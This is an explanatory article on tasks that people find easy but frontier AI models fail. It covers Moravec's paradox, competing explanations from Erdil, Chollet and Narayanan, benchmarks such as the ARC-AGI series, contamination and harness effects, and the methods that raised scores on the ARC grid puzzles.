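# Tasks that are easy for humans but hard for frontier AI models

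## What counts as a task that is easy for people and hard for models

The most capable AI models have long failed at some tasks that ordinary people do with little effort. Examples are solving puzzles made of coloured grids, answering trick questions, counting the objects in a picture and learning a small game without instructions. Researchers collect such tasks into human-easy tests, choosing items that people without special training can pass but current frontier models fail. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available at a given date, so the list of tasks changes as models improve.

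In September 2026 OpenAI reported formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Models from several companies nevertheless failed a simple counting question published that November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). The question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four).

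### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed this kind of mismatch decades before frontier AI models existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to get them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is the more general claim that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec attributed this pattern to evolution, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the claim.

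The observation came from laboratory work, which Moravec described in a later essay, *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but even the best programs for controlling a robot could need hours to locate some blocks and lift them off a table, and many attempts failed altogether. Similarly, two computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level as long as someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

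In 1988, the hard tasks in Moravec's paradox were mostly ones that depend on having a body. In the later essay, Moravec added common sense and visual problem solving to the list of things computers did badly. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contained no information about what people, diseases or bicycles are. Recognising everyday objects in photographs dropped off the list after a deep learning breakthrough around 2012.

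Recent papers apply the paradox to tasks that happen entirely on a screen. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of language models playing the 1977 text adventure *Zork*, lists "understanding context" alongside recognising objects and finding one's way around. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) applies it to spotting the odd item out in an image, a task included in the paper's SalBench test. *KidVis* (2026) applies it to elementary visual tasks that the researchers think a six-year-old can do.

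Moravec counted intelligence tests among the things that computers could do easily. Yet the ARC-AGI series, the best-known recent set of tests designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), consists largely of abstract puzzles that could appear in an intelligence test. Someone who cites Moravec's paradox to explain a failure on a grid puzzle is therefore making a different claim from Moravec's, and in one respect the opposite one.

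The idea of a jagged profile is looser than Moravec's paradox and fits the recent evidence better. A model has a jagged profile if it excels at hard tasks but fails at some simple ones. If tasks were listed in order of their difficulty for people, a school pupil's successes would mostly stop somewhere along the list, whereas a model's would run far past that point but leave gaps near the start. Moravec's paradox also predicts where the gaps will be. Kelly and colleagues trace the idea of jaggedness to a 2023 study of office work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to 2024 remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, calls the term imprecise, arguing that a model's strengths simply follow its training.

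### Models, tests and the software between them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A base model here means one that answers without extended reasoning first, though developers also use the term for a model fresh from its first round of training. A reasoning model has been trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Take a riddle about something that starts out high up, ends up ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A base model might immediately answer "a sugar cube", while a reasoning model might check a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean against each clue before choosing the coffee bean. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model.

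Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Companies label the levels differently. *VISTA* (2026), for instance, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 at "extra-high" and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at "max". The same model can give quite different results at different levels, so a score means little without the level.

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. It is not always obvious whether a test depends on the ability to process images. People see a grid puzzle as coloured squares, but testers can give a model the same puzzle as rows of whole numbers, with one number for each colour. If the model fails the numerical version, the cause cannot be that it misread an image.

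A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and with a human baseline. The human baseline is the human result that the testers chose for the comparison, such as an average, a median, or the combined result of a panel.

If every question on a benchmark is public, the answers can end up in a model's training data, even if nobody intends it. Test-makers therefore keep some questions hidden from developers. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games, has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are used only in the competition and by a very limited number of partners. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the other half to test commercial models. It calls that half "semi-private" because each test sends the games to a company's servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions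 and held back the rest.

Hiding the questions does not fully prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data, because close relatives are easy to make. A developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the style of a public benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or by design. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grid puzzles in numerical form. The instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or specify which colour each number stood for, but the model used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but not that it included the hidden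 answers.

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. It can change a model's score enormously. In a variant of an ARC-AGI-3 game code-named TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored nothing without a harness and close to full marks with one from Duke University that lets a model run code to look back through its earlier moves. Kelly and colleagues avoided the issue by asking single questions with no tools. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps harnesses out of its official results because a carefully built one may contain a good deal of its builder's own insight into the game.

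### What "easy for humans" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different facts about people, and test-makers do not always say which one they have established.

Sometimes a task counts as easy if most people succeed at it. Kelly and colleagues gave the original version of each question to four people, who worked alone with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and dropped the question unless at least three of them got it right. Four people is a small sample for judging what most people can do.

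Sometimes a task counts as easy for people if some members of a panel can do it. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each ARC-AGI-3 game and kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a game could count as easy even if eight of the ten failed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule. It means that some people can solve each game on a first try, though a reader could easily think it describes the typical person.

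In a third sense, a task is easy if it merely feels effortless, as listing the capital letters in a sentence does. When Kelly and colleagues gave their four raters a question of this sort, three of them left out a letter or added one. People judge ease by whether they know what to do, but they can still slip when carrying out a dull procedure. This sense probably has the most influence on public discussion, because the examples that spread online are the ones that look absurdly simple. Kelly and colleagues also made this impression one of their criteria, requiring that a failure be shocking given what else the model can do. They then tested the impression on actual people, which those who post screenshots of failures rarely do.

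### What "hard for models" can mean

The strongest claim is that no model has ever solved the task. BP35, another ARC-AGI-3 game, was an example in early 2026, though results were on record for only one model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on it without a harness and with the Duke harness that had worked so well in TR87. Such claims need a date because later models may solve the task. By September 2026, a model had matched the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 as a whole.

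A task can also be hard in the sense that models solve it only with a lot of reasoning or many wasted moves. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* typically take a person about a minute. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an average of 32 tokens of reasoning per question. At maximum effort it wrote 6,340, about two hundred times as many, and was far more dependable. In a game, a model may finish a level but need ten times as many actions as a person would.

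Finally, a model may solve a task only sometimes. Kelly and colleagues put every question to every model six times. On some questions, the same model was right on a few tries and wrong on the others, even though the text and picture were identical each time. Such a model arguably has the ability but is too inconsistent to rely on. A screenshot of one mistake doesn't show whether the model fails the task always or only sometimes.

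People who build human-easy tests also have to look for questions that models fail, and the bar for failure can be low. Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries each, so a question that the models answered correctly in 19 of 20 attempts could have qualified. They acknowledge that their results describe how models do on questions selected to expose weaknesses. A test of this design cannot measure how often models fail on the easy questions that people ask them every day.

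### The main tests

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, presents each new version as a response to weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed. Other teams built tests around words or pictures. Among earlier tests of this kind, Kelly and colleagues list SimpleBench and ObviousBench, which consist of simple text questions, and BLINK, which tests basic visual perception.

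| Test | Date | What the taker must do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples, then apply it | Fluid intelligence: solving unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | Answer questions in words that call for everyday reasoning | Common sense in text, next to people without special training |
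| BLINK | 2024 | Answer questions about images | Basic visual perception |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Solve grid puzzles in which each step depends on the one before | Reasoning through several steps on still puzzles |
| SalBench | July 2025 | Find the odd item out in an image | Whether a model picks up what catches the human eye at once |
| KidVis | January 2026 | Do elementary visual tasks meant for the level of a six-year-old | Basic visual skills, next to a human baseline |
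| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Discover the rules and the goal of a small game by playing it | Efficiency of learning, in actions relative to first-time human players |
| ObviousBench | July 2026 | Answer simple questions without obvious mistakes | Consistency over repeated tries, in text |
| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | Answer short questions about text and pictures, each in four versions | Consistency over repeated tries and small changes to the question |

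## Explanations of why easy tasks might be hard for machines

Researchers have three main explanations for why machines fail at easy tasks, based on the evolution of the human brain, the difference between having a skill and being able to learn one, and gaps in training data. Critics reply that there may be no general pattern to explain, because people notice the easy tasks that machines fail and overlook the many they pass. Few experiments directly address this dispute, so it helps to compare which tasks each explanation predicts will be hard.

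### The evolutionary account

Moravec's explanation is that some human abilities are much older than others. He wrote that humans and their ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of their brains became efficiently organised for these tasks in that time. Rational thinking of the kind that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People overlook their skill at seeing because everyone has it. Until computers arrived, they also had nothing better at reasoning to compare themselves with, so they didn't notice how weak they were at it.

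Arithmetic shows how large that weakness can be. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, a record in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates how much computing the brain does. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. As a check, Moravec compared this figure with the speed of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion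 Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was about a thirtieth as fast. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as at what it evolved to do, but he gave no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

The account predicts the order in which machines should acquire human abilities. In 1997 Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. A model that miscounts coffee mugs in a picture fits this order well. A model that leaves out a letter when it lists the capitals in a sentence fits badly, because humans developed writing much later than reasoning, so it should be easier for machines. Failures on abstract grid puzzles also fit badly.

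In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out another exception. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore tries to work out more precisely where the brain should be hard to match.

The argument begins with the size of the human genome, which Erdil estimates holds about 400 megabytes of information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells, and storing even one byte for each would take 250,000 times as much space. The genome is therefore too small to encode people's skills directly. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and the way the brain learns, and each person has to learn the rest. Moravec made a similar comparison in 1998 and added that an insect's genome is large enough to specify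 every connection in its small nervous system.

Erdil then compares the brain with AI systems on computing power, data and algorithms. The brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, about as many as a single high-end AI chip. A person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, which makes 10^23 to 10^25 operations in total. By 2024, training a frontier model took at least that much computation, and far more data than anyone takes in during a lifetime. Erdil infers that if people still do better at a task, their brains must have better algorithms for it.

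Erdil expects the brain to keep such an advantage only in abilities that are old enough for natural selection to have refined them, and where being better at them made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but a gifted communicator gains little among others who communicate badly. The general reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is valuable but too new. He admits he is assuming that there was a much better design for evolution to find, and that the poor performance of AI systems at some tasks suggests this but does not prove it.

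The essay also explains why old skills feel easy. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, and skills that have been under selection for a long time vary little between people. Genetic differences might make one mathematician ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. The larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier machines should take over the task, a prediction that can be made without knowing the skill's history. Erdil expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and parts of management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

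However, variation between people is hard to measure. Under a repost of Erdil's essay, one reader suggested that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it, and pointed to Olympic gymnasts as evidence that physical ability varies enormously. Another replied that an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk a marathon in nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take, but would still lose to the best chess players if given 4.5 times as long to think. This compares a ratio of finishing times with the chance of winning a game, and which skill varies more depends partly on the scale used.

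*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. Three AI models scored each task on how much people differ in how well they do it, how much training data exists, how much it depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering ranked as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. This agrees with Erdil's forecast but does little to confirm it, because the models judged the tasks by Erdil's own criteria without attempting them, and their instructions used software debugging as an example of a task with plentiful data.

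### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that a high score on a task reveals little about a machine unless one knows how the machine became good at it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and uses four terms to make this definition precise.

Skill is how well the system does at a task on average, once it has finished learning. Priors are the relevant information that it had at the start, whether from evolution or from a programmer. Experience is the relevant information that it picked up while learning, leaving out anything it already knew. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. In simplified form, a system's intelligence at one task is

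skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and its overall intelligence is an average over many tasks, weighted by how much one values each.

Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. He defines generalisation difficulty as how much must be added to the shortest program that does perfectly in training to turn it into the shortest program that does well in the test. An example in the paper, using labelled points on a line, shows how the simplest rule that fits past experience can fail on a new case. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". Both fit a very short rule that labels points above zero true and the rest false. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that remembers both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

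Because Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, it gives different scores to systems that a test of skill would rank as equal. Suppose two systems start with the same priors and learn a game to the same standard, one in ten lessons and the other in a hundred. Even if both take all hundred lessons, Chollet counts only ten as experience for the fast learner, because the other ninety taught it nothing new. If each useful lesson counts as one unit and the priors count as ten, the divisor is 20 for the fast learner and 110 for the slow one. By this measure, the fast learner is five and a half times as intelligent at this game.

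On this view, jagged profiles are surprising only because people judge machines the way they judge each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and can probably learn other things too. A machine can reach the same skill in other ways. It could store a good move for an enormous number of positions and, in a new position, play the move stored for the closest match. Developers can produce skill this way by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players well below the top level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

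People have advantages that make certain tasks feel easy. Chollet draws on a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Human performance can collapse when a task is changed so that these assumptions no longer help. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

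Chollet's account therefore predicts that a model will do well on tasks its training covered thoroughly, however hard people find them, and badly on tasks that require it to adapt to something new, however simple they are. It does not treat seeing and moving as special cases. The account also implies that practice on many similar puzzles can raise a model's test score without making it better at learning anything else. Chollet created the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to try to apply his definition. In 2019 he believed that deep learning systems generalised only to situations close to their training data, though he allowed that later methods might do better.

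Chollet's definition of intelligence is difficult to apply to a frontier model. He says that comparing how much experience each side needed is fair only if both sides are tested on the same range of tasks, can reach the same level of skill, and have similar priors. No one can calculate the quantities in the definition exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence means only that, though Chollet did not present his definition as the only true one.

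Researchers also disagree about whether to measure AI against humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world, and that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Chollet agrees that people are specialised, but concludes that tests should still use human tasks because researchers can't sensibly assess any others. Either way, "easy" describes how well a task suits people.

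### What nobody writes down

A simpler explanation is that models lack practice. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and people rarely write down what everyone knows, for instance that a cup must be upright before you pour tea into it. The problem is older than language models. In 1991 Moravec described Cyc, a ten-year project in Texas to build a database of common sense. Its developers expected to need more than a hundred million sentences about everyday objects and actions.

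Some knowledge is hard to put into words. A cyclist can't fully explain how to balance, and an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) notes that such tacit knowledge is an obstacle to training language models because it is difficult to turn into text. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) suggests that other kinds of input would help, since a system could learn from the relations between words and, say, pictures. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this would be enough for physical skills. Current models learn from fixed collections of text, images and video, whereas a human fingertip has roughly 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, which supply information while the hand is moving.

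Missing data can make any task hard for a machine, whether or not people find it easy. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a cancer specialist's work, which few people would call easy. The specialist looks at the same scans and laboratory results as an AI classifier, but the paper argues that the work also depends on practical knowledge of people and circumstances, and that this knowledge is lost when people try to formalise it.

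If missing data is the cause, models should improve when developers supply the right examples, and they should make mistakes where their training text strongly suggests the wrong answer. The errors that Kelly and colleagues analysed provide some evidence for the second prediction. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or had accepted a false premise. A famous riddle appears on the internet many times with its usual answer, while a newly altered version does not appear at all. The evolutionary account does not explain such mistakes.

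This explanation is easy to overuse, because anyone can attribute a failure to missing training examples after it happens, and outsiders usually cannot check. A real test would estimate the amount of relevant training data before looking at the model's performance. Schaal's scores suggest that such a test might be informative for better-paid jobs. These jobs tended to look easier to automate overall but also seemed to require more tacit knowledge, so explanations that lead to the same predictions for many tasks may lead to different ones here.

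### Is there a pattern to explain?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan doubts that the pattern exists. He writes that testing it would mean taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. He argues that AI researchers who say the paradox holds are considering only the tasks that interest their field. Football interests them because people show that it can be done and machines cannot yet do it, and web search because it is useful to have a machine do what people do badly. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or seem hopeless for both, get little attention.

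The table below sorts some of Narayanan's examples into four groups. The numbers are invented to show how the argument works.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing noughts and crosses (150 tasks) | Playing football (50 tasks) |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web (50 tasks) | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts (150 tasks) |

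In this imaginary world the paradox is false. Of the 200 tasks that are easy for people, 150 are also easy for machines. Now suppose that people notice nine in ten of the tasks where people and machines differ, because these are surprising, but only one in ten of the rest. Among the tasks that are easy for people, they will notice 45 that are hard for machines and 15 that are easy for machines. Machines will seem to struggle with 75% of easy tasks, when the true figure is 25%. The same thing happens in reverse with tasks that are hard for people, so an observer who trusts these impressions will conclude that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

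Such a bias could come from what researchers find interesting or from what people remember. People are more likely to remember a chatbot that can prove a theorem but can't count mugs than a calculator that adds two numbers correctly or a forecasting program that fails to predict a war.

Human-easy tests go further and collect only tasks from the upper right-hand group, those that are easy for humans but hard for models. The questions that Kelly and colleagues selected show that such tasks exist, but not how large the group is compared with the others, and another thousand questions selected in the same way would not show that either. Researchers can still use such a test to compare models or track their progress on tasks of this kind.

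The selection argument shows that striking examples can't establish the paradox, but the paradox could still be true. Narayanan's alternative, that the paradox mainly reflects what the AI community finds worth working on, is as untested as the paradox.

Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary account. Moravec was thinking of reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. These programs did well in small worlds with fixed rules but failed outside them, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Narayanan suspects that human reasoning, though it evolved recently, relies on much older abilities and can't be learned separately from them. He suggests that it may matter more whether a machine can check its own work. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, but a program has no immediate way to tell whether a legal argument is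 good.

AI's recent progress in mathematics fits both Erdil's and Narayanan's views, so it does not show which is right. Kelly and colleagues list a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among AI's achievements in 2026. It was written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Erdil expected early progress in mathematics because abstract reasoning is a recent ability in which people differ widely. Narayanan's suggestion would also lead us to expect progress there, because computers can check formal proofs automatically.

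### What a fair test would need

A fair test would begin with a list of tasks that someone compiled without looking at how models perform. Researchers would draw a random sample from it, decide in advance what counts as hard, give every task to both people and machines under the same conditions, and keep the dull tasks in the results. The Department of Labor's database could be a starting point because it was designed to describe jobs, but it leaves out everything people do outside work. There is no complete list of human tasks, so the results of even a careful test would apply only to the list it used.

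Several studies from 2026 come closer to this in narrow areas, but their results differ on whether the relationship is positive or negative. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that involve finding the most likely explanation of some facts. People and models tended to fail the same problems, with a correlation of 0.67. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 85% of the time on those that at least three-quarters got right.

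*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared whole exams instead of single questions. Across 18 Vietnamese state exams, it found no detectable link between pupils' marks and any model's marks. Pupils did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. With only 18 exams, the study could have missed a moderate link in either direction.

Older experiments on people also provide tasks that were not chosen for how well AI does on them. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models tasks that behavioural economists use to make volunteers work. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists consider demanding, but did poorly at counting zeros, which they consider less demanding. This only partly fits Moravec's paradox, because the models also had trouble with Sudoku, which takes people effort. *CogGym* (2026) gathered 258 psychology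 experiments, favouring ones in which people do nearly as well as possible. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. On those, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues found the clearest negative correlation when they compared categories of questions they had written to make models fail. These results are compatible if difficulty depends on different things within one kind of task than it does between kinds. Among problems of one kind, a longer or more confusing problem is likely to be harder for both humans and models. Between kinds, difficulty depends largely on what evolution and schooling have prepared humans to do and what training has prepared models to do.

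Even a perfect sample of tasks would not show which explanation is right unless it included tasks for which the explanations predict different results. One example is an unfamiliar kind of abstract puzzle that requires neither good eyesight nor specialist knowledge. A model should solve it if abstract reasoning is easy for machines because it evolved recently in humans, but should fail if models need training on similar puzzles.

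## Grid puzzles with hidden answers: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of abstract puzzles, each meant to be new to whoever attempts it. They come close to the kind of task on which the explanations above differ. Language models failed almost all of the puzzles for several years. By November 2026 the best model solved more than 95% of the hidden test puzzles in both collections, but it was unclear how much of this success came from practice on similar puzzles.

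### The format

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, but the test-taker gets two attempts.

The puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond the basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes mentioned above, which psychologists call core knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, children typically acquire it before the age of four.

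Here is a small invented puzzle in the same format. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
Example 1     0 2 0        0 0 0
              0 0 0   ->   0 0 0
              0 0 0        0 2 0

Example 2     0 0 0        0 0 0
              3 0 0   ->   0 0 0
              0 0 1        3 0 1

Test          2 0 0
              3 0 1   ->   ?
              0 0 0
```

The first example fits several rules. The grid may have turned upside down, the coloured cell may have moved down two rows, or it may have fallen to the bottom. Only the last rule fits the second example, because turning the grid upside down would put the 1 at the top, and moving everything down two rows would push both cells off the grid. In the test, the 3 falls to the bottom of its column, the 2 lands on top of it, and the 1 falls to the bottom of the right-hand column. The answer, row by row, is 0 0 0,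 then 2 0 0, then 3 0 1.

Neither example shows one cell landing on another. People fill this gap by assuming, without noticing, that solid things do not pass through each other. That assumption is part of core knowledge, and a machine has to learn it or have it built in.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles. Of these, 800 are public, and half of those are easier puzzles intended for training. Another 100 are semi-private and used to test commercial models. The last 100 are fully private, and competition entries are tested on them without internet access.

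### Searching for a program

A rule such as "let the coloured cells fall" is effectively a short computer program, and the first successful method searched for such programs. A programmer writes a library of basic operations, such as flipping a grid, recolouring a shape or letting cells fall. A computer tries these operations alone and in combination, keeps any program that reproduces every example, and runs it on the test grid. In the small puzzle, "flip top to bottom" passes the first example but fails the second, so the computer rejects it.

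The number of programs to try grows very quickly with their length. A library of 100 operations allows 100 programs of one step, 10,000 of two steps and 100 million of four. The method also works only if the programmer thought of the right operations in advance.

The first ARC competition drew 913 teams in 2020, and the winner solved 20% of the private puzzles by this kind of brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry that relied on deep learning scored above 1%, that the teams together solved 49% of the private puzzles, and that all the successful teams used some form of brute-force search. Brute-force search could therefore solve nearly half of the test, though few people would call it intelligent.

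Base models did worse than brute force for years. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that developers scaled these models up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles in 2020. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score to 43% without changing the model. His software had it write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, checked them against the examples, and sent the most promising failures back to the model for correction. GPT-4o could evidently write down many rules that it could not find and apply in a single pass.

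### Training on the puzzle itself

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. Test-time training changes them slightly for each new puzzle. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the MindsAI team pioneered this method on ARC in 2023.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of test-time training. The software first turns the puzzle's own examples into practice tasks. If a puzzle has three examples, the software makes three tasks, each time hiding the output of a different example and giving the model the other two examples as a guide.

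The software then makes more tasks by rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids in the same way. In a rotated copy of the small puzzle above, cells would fall sideways in every grid, so the copy would still have a single rule. The model trains briefly on up to 250 such tasks. It stores what it learns in a small set of extra weights, which it uses only for that puzzle.

The model solves several altered copies of the puzzle, and the software reverses the alteration in each answer. Two rounds of voting then select two answers as the model's two attempts.

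In a trial on 80 puzzles, a small model solved about six times as many with test-time training as without it. Leaving out the rotated and recoloured copies cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. A larger model solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles, and 61.9% when combined with program search.

Cole and Osman report similar gains on the private puzzles in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). Voting over altered copies multiplied their model's accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training then roughly tripled it.

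In the 2024 competition, MindsAI reached 55.5% on the private puzzles but did not publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. The previous best score was 33%. The leading entries combined direct prediction of the output grid with program search, because the two methods tended to solve different puzzles. Chollet and colleagues note that neither method alone scored above about 40%.

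Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's system CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in the 2025 competition, is an even purer version of the idea. It has only 76,000 weights, sets them at random before each puzzle, and then trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, looking for a compact description of it. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Contamination cannot explain this result, because the network has no earlier training data. Any prior knowledge it has comes from its design.

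### Reasoning at length

In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test an early version of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles when it worked through each one six times, at an estimated cost of $26 a puzzle. Its score rose to 87.5% when it worked through each puzzle 1,024 times, at an estimated $4,560 a puzzle.

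According to the foundation's token counts, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt at a puzzle at both settings. The extra money at the higher setting therefore paid for about 170 times as many attempts, rather than longer reasoning in each one. The additional attempts raised the score by 12 percentage points.

The costs are uncertain because OpenAI later released a different version of o3. The foundation based the figures above on the price of a related product, o3-pro. Chollet and colleagues had earlier estimated $200 and $20,000 a puzzle. By comparison, the foundation paid people about $5 a puzzle.

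Long reasoning resembles program search, except that the programs are written in ordinary language. A model proposes a rule, applies it to the examples in words, and tries another if the rule doesn't fit. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* quotes output from QwQ 32B that considers whether each input row appears three times in the output, then breaks off with "Wait" to look at the third row.

Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model judging which looked promising, but he called this speculation. He also pointed out that a model checking a rule in words can make a mistake in the check, whereas a computer runs a Python program exactly.

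OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the training set exists to teach the format, but it means o3 had already seen similar puzzles before it was tested. The foundation had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had contributed to the score. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 53% at medium effort.

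Even so, the increase from GPT-4o's 5% was too large to dismiss. Language models could solve such puzzles within the year, so the earlier failures of base models had not shown a limit on language models in general.

### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly because its makers had found faults in ARC-AGI-1. Brute-force search could solve too many of the puzzles. All the competitions had also used the same 100 private puzzles, and teams had received about 10,000 scores on them. From each score, a team learned a little about whether its latest change had helped, so entries could gradually adapt to those puzzles.

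ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but generally has larger grids, more objects and more ideas in each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe several ways in which its puzzles combine rules:

- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape.
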